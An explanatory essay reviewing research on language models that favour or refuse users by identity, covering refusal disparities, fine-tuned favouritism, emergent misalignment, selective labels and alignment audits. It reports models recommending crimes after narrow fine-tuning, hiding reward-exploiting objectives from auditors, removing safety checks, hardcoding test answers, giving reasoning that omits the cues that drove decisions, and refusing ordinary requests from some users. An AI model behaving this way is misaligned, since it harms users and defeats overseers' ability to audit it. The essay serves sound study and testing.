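Safety rules may account for some refusals. In the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the Black and White personas had the two highest refusal rates, 14.7% and 12.3%, while the Asian persona wasn't among the top five. Safety training that made models more likely to refuse prompts with those two labels might explain this, whereas prejudice against Black people wouldn't explain why the White persona came second. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) warns that models may refuse prompts about North Koreans because of sanctions, not bias against a nationality. Haq and Saldías also attribute Gemma's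 refusals to safety filters, but only 38 of the 1,743 refusals cited a policy, and the White persona had the most of these. The unfinished sentences may have confused Gemma, though that wouldn't explain why it was confused more often when the user said he was Black.

Artificial personas could exaggerate any of these effects. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may be caricatures. Some of Claude's mocking replies imitated broken English, so it may have been playing along with a cartoonish character. But a chatbot that remembers details from earlier conversations may hold something very like a biography of its user, so such a test is more realistic for regular users than for someone who asks a single anonymous question.

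To show that narrow training caused a difference in treatment, researchers would need to inspect the training examples or train copies of the model on different examples, as experimenters do when they deliberately teach a model to favour some users. Without that evidence, the unequal treatment could come from a learned proxy, a copied prejudice or a rule the developer intended.

### When is it legitimate to consider who is asking?

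Treating people differently is sometimes right. Age can change the right dose of a medicine, and where someone lives can change the right legal advice. A useful test is whether the attribute itself affects what a good answer would be or only stands in for something else. *Safer for Whom?* adds biographies to real questions from an eating disorder forum, varying the user's vulnerability to eating disorders, body mass index, gender and race. A user's vulnerability is a good reason to answer a question about fasting more carefully, but her race isn't. Doctors had checked that the right answers to Weeber and colleagues' medical questions didn't depend on the user's demographic group, so a model that gave men and women different answers was making an error.

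Adapting an explanation is also different from withholding it. Claude could have explained the technical terms to the villager in simpler language, which might have made the answer more useful to him, but it refused to answer at all. Refusing some information to a 13-year-old is easier to justify, because a user's age can affect how dangerous the information is. That reasoning wouldn't justify refusing to give the same child a conservative argument on the grounds that young people tend to be liberal.

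In the invented example, the warehouse clerk's job matters because it determines which delivery records she is entitled to see. It doesn't show whether she is honest, and her dialect shows neither her honesty nor which records she may see. Even when a job is relevant, the assistant shouldn't rely on the user's own claim about it, since anyone can claim to be an engineer. The company could check the staff directory instead.

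The hardest cases involve attributes that do predict an outcome. Suppose older borrowers repaid their loans more often than younger ones. A lender could argue that considering age makes its decisions more accurate. A reliable young applicant could reply that she is being judged by the behaviour of other people her age, and that the lender should look at her own record. The lender's argument also depends on the pattern holding among future applicants. The models in Lerman and Dover's study had no repayment records, so there is no evidence that the extra $5,000 for men reflected a real difference in risk.

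## How far does narrow training about whom to favour spread?

Fine-tuning can teach a language model to favour some users over others, but in the most direct test so far, the preference hardly spread beyond the subject used to teach it. Other narrow training has had much broader effects. Models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of insecure code or wrong car advice recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. If the invented assistant has learned to favour engineers when they ask for files, it matters whether that preference stays limited to file requests or spreads to other situations.

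### Siding with people who like the same fruit

In late 2025, a small research team trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, to treat users differently according to their taste in fruit. The team wanted to know whether this "tribalism" would carry over to more serious divisions, such as party politics. They used fruit because the model's earlier safety training might have interfered with training on political examples.

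Each training example assigned the model a preference, such as a love of limes, and gave the user either the same taste or the opposite one. The user then asked about something unrelated to fruit. In the selective agreement experiment, users stated or implied a view on language research or politics and asked whether the model agreed with a claim. The example answer sided with the user if the user shared the model's taste in fruit, and against the user if their tastes were opposed.

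The team used about 4,000 examples, half showing agreement and half disagreement. It also balanced the two subjects and how often "A" and "B" were the right choice. In earlier attempts, the model had picked up accidental habits, such as always arguing for answer B.

The model learned the rule for fruit. The team then tested it with film genres instead of fruit, and with questions about philosophy instead of language research and politics. It used the same 100 questions for users who shared the model's taste in films and users who didn't. Averaged over three random seeds, the results did not differ significantly from the original model's in either condition.

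A version trained on 25% agreement and 75% disagreement never learned to distinguish the two kinds of user, but it became more likely to disagree with both. Its agreement with users who shared its taste fell from 83.5% to 69.0%, and its agreement with the others fell from 72.0% to 67.0%. The gap between the groups shrank from 11.5 points to 2, whereas tribalism would have widened it. Both gaps are uncertain because the samples are small.

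In a second experiment, on selective help, the team trained the model on 6,000 helpful answers to exam questions and 6,000 refusals or evasions. The helpful answers went to users who shared the model's taste in fruit or mentioned only unrelated facts about themselves, such as a love of hiking. The refusals and evasions went to users with the opposite taste. For the test, the team replaced fruit with political parties.

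The effect of this training spread a little. In one test, the prompt described the model as a supporter of the Democrats and the user as a Republican. The user asked for the smallest prime number ending in 5. The model noted that 5 is prime and ends in 5, then replied that it didn't know the answer. The evasion disappeared when the prompt described the user only by traits associated with being a Republican. The team judged these results by reading examples and did not measure how often the evasion occurred.

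The failure with indirect cues is mildly reassuring, because an accidental profile would usually consist of such cues. However, the team tested only one model, and the film test changed both the preference and the subject of the questions. The team didn't test films with the original subjects or fruit with philosophy, so the results don't show which change stopped the rule from spreading.

The rule was also harder to apply than a fixed profile, because the model had to compare its own stated taste with the user's. An assistant that trusts engineers only has to recognise an engineer, so a fixed profile might carry over to new subjects more easily. The team also wrote the favouritism into the example answers, so a model that favoured those users had correctly learned what it was taught. The experiments test how far a taught preference spreads, but they don't test whether one can arise by mistake.

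### Bad advice that spread to other subjects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a much simpler lesson than whom to favour could spread widely, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code led a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model had apparently learned from the intent the code implied as well as from the code itself.

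In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the effect depended on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers from any of these fields, but not on correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

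Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, o3-mini. Rewarding wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, even though it received only a score for each answer and had no bad text to imitate. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

The effects of narrow training can also spread only partly. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on programming tasks, the models gave no misaligned answers on the main test. But they were more likely to claim results from tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal, which a test for open malice alone would have missed.

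The evidence from human-written examples is mixed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real insecure code and poor mathematics answers, among other datasets, and found less than 1% misalignment as long as the model stayed coherent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found broader effects when they trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Fine-tuning may therefore cause some of the misalignment by weakening earlier safety training, whatever the new examples teach.

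### How much of a lesson spreads?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely behaviour on new subjects follows behaviour on the subject used in training. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively, varying settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data. Their formula is

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

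where p_trained is how often the model shows the behaviour on the training subject and p_new is how often it does so on another. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly a change on the training subject carries over, and α sets the starting level.

With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gave unsafe advice on half of medical questions would do so on about 16% of home repair questions. If the medical rate rose to 98%, the home repair rate would rise to about 50%. Changing most of the ordinary training settings only moved models along the same line. A developer who used these settings to reduce the spread would therefore mainly weaken the behaviour the model was trained to show.

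The effect depended partly on which layers were trained. The slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change, compared with 0.37 for the last three. Differences between models also limited how well the results could be predicted. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results for a model they had left out of the calculation, the predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery.

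Models that learned to flatter users on legal questions did so at nearly the same rate on financial, security and sports questions, regardless of which layers had changed. In the fruit experiment, by contrast, the rule "agree with the user if your tastes match" did not carry over to new subjects. The condition may be the part that failed to spread, but the two studies used different models and data, so comparing them can't confirm this.

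### When a familiar character fits the examples

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining, such as a villain, a cynic or a careless adviser. If the training examples give wrong advice about cars, the model can fit them by becoming more like the careless adviser. That character would also give bad advice about money, medicine and the law, so the model starts to do the same.

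Wang and colleagues looked for such characters using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Such a character, in some cases a "bad boy" persona, also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models trained to give bad advice.

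Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested the explanation differently, in a single 14-billion-parameter model. Before any bad fine-tuning, he identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the identified directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow lesson, so the experiment doesn't show that the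 character was responsible only for the spread.

Nadaf's results also cast doubt on whether the security course control generalises. After he fine-tuned his model on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the same code was presented as teaching material. The implied intent made a small difference to the first training step, but it didn't have the expected effect on the model's final answers.

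Another possibility is that the broad change is a by-product of how training adjusts the network, because some adjustments that improve performance on the examples may also affect unrelated behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Soligo's group in which general misalignment was easier to learn than misalignment confined to one field. They tried several learning schedules, but none produced a model that had learned the risky financial advice equally well and was clearly less misaligned elsewhere.

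How far narrow training spreads also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned, while others became slightly safer. A result from one model may therefore not hold for another.

### Broad lessons from harmless examples

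A model that learns bad habits from insecure code or wrong advice has not necessarily misgeneralised from correct feedback, because the examples themselves are bad. Related work on *weird generalisation* comes closer to that case. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to use old-fashioned bird names could lead it to adopt a broader nineteenth-century persona, even though nothing in the names called for Victorian opinions.

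A few harmless facts in a prompt can have a similar effect without any fine-tuning. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born, with true answers in the first person. After about ten facts, the model identified itself as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. About six facts were enough to make it identify as Hitler half the time.

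*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* explains this as a choice between one broad explanation and many narrow ones. Suppose a model starts with odds of one to a million that it should speak as Hitler, and each fact is ten times as likely if it should speak as him than if it should not. Six facts bring the odds to even, and ten bring them to 10,000 to one. The alternative is a separate exception for each answer. If each exception independently had a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that ten were all right would be one in ten billion. A single character can therefore be the more probable explanation even if it started out very unlikely.

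The same reasoning could apply to an assistant trained to give full answers to engineers and short ones to clerks. Snobs are familiar characters in fiction, and one who looks down on clerks probably looks down on cleaners too. If a snobbish character explained the training examples better than a rule about two jobs, the assistant might start treating cleaners badly even though none appeared in its training. This is only a hypothesis, and the fruit experiment gives it little support. However, a character who refuses to help with arithmetic because someone dislikes limes is probably rare in pretraining text, so the training in that experiment may have had no familiar character to strengthen.

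### What keeps a lesson local

Adding examples of the opposite behaviour to training can keep a model from applying a lesson too widely. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose post-training data is public. About 250 of its training examples corrected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model then also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with added examples that accepted true claims, the models made this mistake less often but still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

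Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they mixed correct and wrong answers in training sets of 6,000. GPT-4o showed misalignment when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% were wrong, so correct examples can keep misalignment out of a model's answers without preventing the internal change.

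Contrasting examples can also teach a model to apply a lesson only when a cue is present. Berczi and colleagues trained a model on specially tagged facts about Hitler mixed with untagged facts about an ordinary AI assistant, and it adopted the Hitler persona only when the tag was present. The balanced fruit data may have worked in the same way, by teaching the model to react only to a clash over fruit. In the data with mostly disagreement, the fruit was a less useful cue, and the model became more contrary in general. In another experiment, a model trained without counter-examples also favoured similar politicians.

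Giving the invented assistant's pilot equal numbers of "trust" and "refuse" labels wouldn't by itself stop the assistant from relying on the profile, because the pilot would still have too few distinguishing cases.

A model may need more explicit cues to apply a rule it learned from a small dataset than an association it absorbed from large amounts of text. In the selective help experiment, a party label triggered the new rule but hints about party did not. In the experiments by Hofmann's group, dialect alone was enough to bring out negative judgements, but those models had probably learned the association from large amounts of text. A few thousand examples may teach a rule about a clearly labelled group without connecting it to all the ways that people reveal their membership.

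### Could a profile of allies arise by accident?

Researchers have not shown that ordinary training can accidentally give a model a broad profile of allies. To show this, they would need a model that received correct feedback, learned to favour one type of person because of a gap in its training examples, and then extended that favouritism to new situations or to other people it grouped with that type. Separate experiments have demonstrated parts of this process.

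Murray and colleagues showed that accidental cues arise in ordinary training. Developers assemble post-training data from many collections, and the writing style of one collection can become a cue for the behaviour it teaches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses came from a single programming collection. The model then wrote unrequested code for people who used formal vocabulary. In the same data, 220 examples out of about 940,000 concerned the model's own identity, and they led it to sometimes claim that its developer had also made other companies' models.

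Similar mistakes occur in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" when someone asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Most of these cues concern the wording, format or topic of a request, not who makes it. But formal vocabulary is also part of the invented assistant's profile, and some people use it more often than others. If training data can accidentally link formal English to code, it could plausibly link it to trust as well.

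IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models trained by reinforcement learning came to rely on superficial cues such as writing style. This could lead them to behave safely for an auditor and unsafely for an ordinary user. The researchers deliberately built the loophole into the training, so the experiment shows that a model can find and use such a cue but doesn't measure how often such cues occur naturally.

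Training about some groups can also affect others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to reduce bias for the five demographic personas they served worst. The average bias for the other 58 personas didn't change significantly, but this average concealed harm to at least one of them. In one model, Bielik, the five worst-served personas were all American before fine-tuning and all elderly Chinese people afterwards. The measured bias for one of these, an older Chinese man, rose by 251%.

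That study changed how well a model served different groups, not whom it trusted, and the researchers chose the target groups deliberately. To test whether a model can learn a profile of allies by accident, researchers could train some copies on correctly labelled requests from one department and others on requests from many, then compare how the copies treated people whose jobs and dialects appeared in neither set. If the single-department copies favoured people who merely resembled that department's engineers, that would show an accidental preference spreading. If they favoured only the engineers, the problem would be narrower but would still harm the warehouse clerk.

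## Why is the error hard to detect from outside?

An outside observer can usually see only a system's inputs and outputs. If the invented assistant has learned to trust engineers who write formal English, it makes the same decisions on familiar requests as an assistant that trusts honest people. Requests that would expose the difference may be missing from the company's tests or too rare for random testing to catch. The company may also never learn what the right decision was. A *black-box test*, which uses only inputs and outputs, can still find the error, but it works best when the tester suspects which cue matters.

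### A test with the same gap as the training examples

Held-out requests from the company's pilot have the same gap as its training examples. In the smaller pilot described earlier, a random test of 200 people would include two trustworthy outsiders on average and none 13% of the time.

A larger test from the same pilot would include more people whose trustworthiness doesn't match their profile, but the profile rule would still score higher than a rule that judged trustworthiness with 5% error. Testing on requests from another source helps if the profile is a poor guide to trustworthiness there. But DeGrave's group found that some irrelevant cues separated sick from healthy patients in the same way in two unrelated collections of X-rays.

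### Refused people can't prove the system wrong

Once the assistant is in use, the company can compare some of its decisions with what happened next. The company may eventually notice the loss if the assistant trusts a fraudster. But an honest clerk who is refused a file never gets the chance to show that she would have used it properly.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether he would have returned for his hearing. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease, estimates of how well doctors diagnose it can be wrong, because nobody knows the true condition of the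 rest.

In the worked example, the assistant trusts 100 people in every 1,000, and 80 of them turn out to be trustworthy. In the company's records, the assistant therefore appears to be right 80% of the time. Across all 1,000 people, it is right only 26% of the time, because it also refuses 720 trustworthy outsiders. None of those mistakes appears in the records. If the company retrained the assistant on the recorded outcomes, the new examples would contain no outsiders.

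The missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a replacement would be better. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this difficulty from his time advising a company that made small loans. He could check whether borrowers had repaid where his model was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient, because those loans had never been made.

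Suppose the company tries a new rule on 1,000 old requests, and the rule would accept 100 that the assistant refused but otherwise agrees with it. If all 100 people were dishonest, the new rule would make 100 more mistakes than the assistant. If all were honest, it would make 100 fewer. D'Amour explains a general formula from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues for the width of this uncertainty:

width = (1 + ℓ) × P(old system refuses and new system accepts)

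Here ℓ is the loss from wrongly refusing someone, with the loss from wrongly accepting someone set to 1. If the two losses are equal, the width is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 per request, or 200 mistakes per 1,000 requests. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

The company also can't compare the share of honest clerks refused with the share of honest engineers refused, which would be the most revealing comparison. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that disparities of this kind can't be determined from the data alone, because they depend on the true outcome. The company would have to add assumptions, for example that refused people are as honest as accepted people with the same recorded details.

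That assumption can fail in two ways. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses decision-makers, such as judges, who observe things that never enter the records. The people they refuse may then differ from the people they accept even when the records match. This is less of a problem for the assistant, because the company can log everything the assistant receives. The assumption can also fail because no comparable people were accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom experts always screen out never appear in the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. The assistant refuses every outsider, so its records contain no evidence of how outsiders would have behaved.

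A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. Suppose the company randomly assigns 1,000 requests to the assistant and 1,000 to human reviewers. The assistant trusts 100 people, 80 of them honest, and the reviewers trust 300, 250 of them honest. Because the assignment is random, both groups contain about the same number of honest people, so the assistant must have refused about 170 more of them than the reviewers did. The reviewers also trusted 30 more dishonest people. The company can learn this without knowing how many honest people either one refused in total.

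Ben-Michael and colleagues proved the underlying result for human decisions made with and without AI advice. The result holds only if the outcome depends on the decision, not on who made it, and one person's decision doesn't affect another's outcome. The trial also provides information about clerks only if the reviewers trust some of them.

### Rare failures and long lists of cues

If a failure affects one user in 1,000, the chance that n random tests all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. That is 61% for 500 tests and 5% for 3,000. In general, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is about three divided by the failure rate.

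A tester can see a failure without recognising its cause. If the assistant also makes ordinary mistakes with 1% of users, 3,000 tests will produce about 30 ordinary mistakes and three caused by the profile. The tester has to notice what those three have in common.

A partial preference is even harder to detect. Suppose the assistant refuses 10% of one group and 5% of everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 430 people from each group. If the group makes up one user in 1,000, a tester who samples users at random needs about 430,000 of them to find 430 members.

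A tester can look for the error by choosing people deliberately, but must first decide which attributes to vary. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as being an engineer or writing formally, make 190 pairs and 1,048,576 complete profiles. Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If none of the 190 pairs affected the AI's trust, about nine or ten would still look significant at the 5% level.

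These numbers overstate the difficulty when the learned rule is simple. A tester can write honest requests and set all twenty attributes at random in each one. Each attribute will then appear in about half the requests, so the same 1,000 requests can test all twenty. A particular combination of two appears in about a quarter of them, and a particular combination of ten in about one in 1,000.

Detection also depends on whether the rule trusts or refuses a narrow group. If the assistant trusted only people with ten particular attributes, it would refuse about 999 in every 1,000 of these honest requests, and the tester would quickly see that something was wrong. The tester would probably miss the error if the assistant refused only those people. An assistant that trusts a narrow profile is therefore hard to catch mainly when nearly everyone in the test fits the profile, as they might if the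 company's engineers tested it on each other.

The tester may also not test for the cue the AI relies on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents relied on individual colour channels, although the original test measured only a preference for colour or shape. Similarly, a tester who varied people's jobs and dialects might not think to vary whether they used the word "elucidate".

### When the stated reasons leave out the cue

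When a tester asks a language model why it refused someone, its explanation can leave out a cue that changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to decide which applicants to interview, using real résumés from information technology and changing the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

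With these simple prompts, the four open models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. Adding realistic details about the employer, such as its name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. The largest gap across the experiments averaged 12 points and reached 15 with a particular instruction. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

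Meta's description of its culture included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the bias. Karvonen and Marks removed these phrases, but the gaps stayed about the same.

The bias was also hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, the gap disappeared for the Meta prompt. It returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for words about race and gender and also asked GPT-4o to review it. Neither check found an explanation that mentioned race or gender.

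In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which developers had trained to reason at length, selected Black applicants and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the only difference was the applicant's apparent race or gender, yet it never acknowledged either in its reasoning. Some of these résumés may have been so borderline that any small change would have altered the decision, but chance wouldn't easily explain why the changes favoured the same groups overall.

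Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on tasks that a model can't do without it. In résumé screening, a model can easily produce a plausible reason for either decision. Its reasoning can still suggest which cues to test, as in the study of programming help, where the models' reasoning mentioned nationality more often than their answers did. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a cue, a tester can't conclude that the cue had no effect.

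Removing an applicant's name may not remove the cue either. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. The models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges. A college may signal things besides race, such as prestige, but an employer who checked only the names would have missed this effect.

### Can developers train a system to report honestly?

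Developers could try to reward a system for saying what it actually believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether this can work when the system may know things its developers can't observe. For example, the assistant might have good evidence that a clerk is honest when its reviewers can't check.

Suppose the reviewers train the assistant to answer the question "Is this person honest?" and reward it when its answer matches their own judgement. They are always right about engineers but would misjudge clerks, and only engineers appear in training. The assistant would therefore get a perfect score whether its goal was to say if the person is honest or to say what the reviewers would conclude. With the second goal, it would call an honest clerk dishonest even if its own evidence suggested she was honest. The paper calls such a system an *evaluation simulator*.

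The paper's main theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The agents under consideration behave optimally in every training situation.
- The reward depends on an evaluator's best guess about the truth.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in at least one other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well in training, so it could produce any of them.

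Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The paper's proof uses its definition of ambiguous goals. Because the evaluator is always right during training, the same policies are best for telling the truth and for matching the evaluator. The two goals require different answers wherever the evaluator is wrong, and the method could produce an agent that matches the evaluator everywhere.

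So no method of this kind can guarantee honesty, but the theorem gives no probability of failure. A method that produced an honest agent 99 times in 100 would be consistent with the theorem.

A related theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training and the agent can learn the pattern in them, every optimal agent will be an evaluation simulator, which in effect copies the evaluators' bias. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

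The fourth assumption may not hold in practice. The inductive bias of real learning methods could favour honest agents, although the theorem gives no reason to expect this. Developers can also use evidence other than behaviour, and the paper suggests research into feedback based on a model's internals. Another option is to extend training to cases the evaluator would have misjudged. This requires a way to find the right answers, but answers that are hidden now may become available later. The paper's example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846.

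The theorem concerns what training can guarantee, so it doesn't rule out detecting the error with tests. Someone who independently knew that the clerk was honest could expose the evaluation simulator by asking about her. The theorem also assumes that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables, and it covers only questions about the world, not why the assistant refused someone. A similar problem could arise there, though, because reviewers can only reward explanations that seem right to them.

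### What auditors have found with different access

Researchers measure how well audits work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking this model directly about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but methods using a sparse autoencoder could recover the objective from the model's internals. In their own study, Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits rarely detected a trained-in favouritism unless the auditors knew whom the model favoured.

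Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained all of them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

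| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Auditor changes the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best auditing tools are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They did better than ordinary chat when another model generated many varied prompts for them, but not when the auditor had to write the prompts itself. Tools with access to the model's internals helped with some models but did not outperform the best black-box tools.

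The auditor's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits when models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, compared with 22.2% when they had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger kind. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An accidental profile also comes from examples, but nobody trains the system to deny it, so it might be easier to find than these results suggest.

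One planted behaviour closely resembles trust based on a narrow profile. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and tools that examined the model's internals didn't help. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had the weaker training against confession.

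The same method might lead the invented assistant to write messages from engineers. Those messages would show only that engineers were common in its training, which could also be true of an assistant that treated everyone fairly. The auditor would still need to compare how the assistant treated engineers and clerks.

Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. In one case, a model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. A tool revealed internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour.

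Audits have also succeeded where the behaviour was more obvious. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, reports that an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with test models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, which is also easier to recognise as wrong than a polite refusal of an honest clerk's request.

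Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. This is another reason planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones.

### Testing pairs that differ only in who is asking

Most of these obstacles become smaller once a tester suspects the right cue. The tester can send the same request twice, changing only what it reveals about the person asking. If the assistant releases a file to an engineer but refuses it to a clerk with the same right to see it, at least one decision is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know whether a real clerk would have behaved honestly, so missing outcomes no longer matter. The tester can also write as many requests from clerks as necessary, so the small size of the group isn't an obstacle.

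The pairs that get different decisions provide the evidence. If the profile had no effect, each of these decisions would be equally likely to favour the engineer or the clerk. Suppose there are ten such pairs and the engineer does better in all ten. If the profile had no effect, the chance that all ten would favour the engineer or all ten would favour the clerk would be 1 in 512.

Testing attributes one or two at a time is practical. With 500 pairs of requests for each attribute or combination, a tester could cover 20 attributes with 10,000 pairs, and all 190 combinations of two attributes with 95,000. Li and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 more requests than either test would need. Testing every complete profile this way would take more than 500 million pairs.

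Karvonen and Marks used paired résumés to find the bias that the models' explanations had left out. Their simpler pairs had suggested that the same models were nearly fair, and the gaps appeared only when the setting was more realistic. Karvonen and Marks describe the possible combinations of contexts, prompts and inputs as a combinatorial explosion, so a negative result is evidence about the settings tested but much weaker evidence about others. The result can also depend on how the test conveys identity. Weeber and colleagues found a bias when they used names, but it disappeared when they stated identity directly.

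It can also be hard for a tester to change only one thing. Rewriting a request in another dialect may alter its meaning or make it less clear. Changing the person's job may change which files she is allowed to see, and then different decisions could both be correct. The tester has to choose a file that both people are allowed to see, or state their permissions.

A paired test shows that a cue affects a decision, but the company would still have to look at the training examples to find out why. The clerk can test much less, since she may be able to send requests only from her own account. If an engineer with the same permissions made the same request in formal English and received the record, that one suspicious pair would be a reason for the company to run more paired tests.

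## What reduces the error, and where does each remedy fail?

If the invented assistant trusts the wrong people, the most direct remedy is to add the missing kinds of people to its training examples. In simple games, a few examples of the missing kind are often enough, but the developers have to know which kind that is. Other remedies include searching for the missing cases automatically, asking a person about ambiguous ones, and preventing fine-tuning from teaching the profile.

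### Adding the missing cases

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of levels greatly increased how often the agents went for the coin, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins placed anywhere in it.

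These agents had never trained with a coin near the start, so training examples don't have to cover every later situation. Similarly, adding honest warehouse clerks to the pilot might also help honest cleaners, if it weakened the link between trust and being an engineer.

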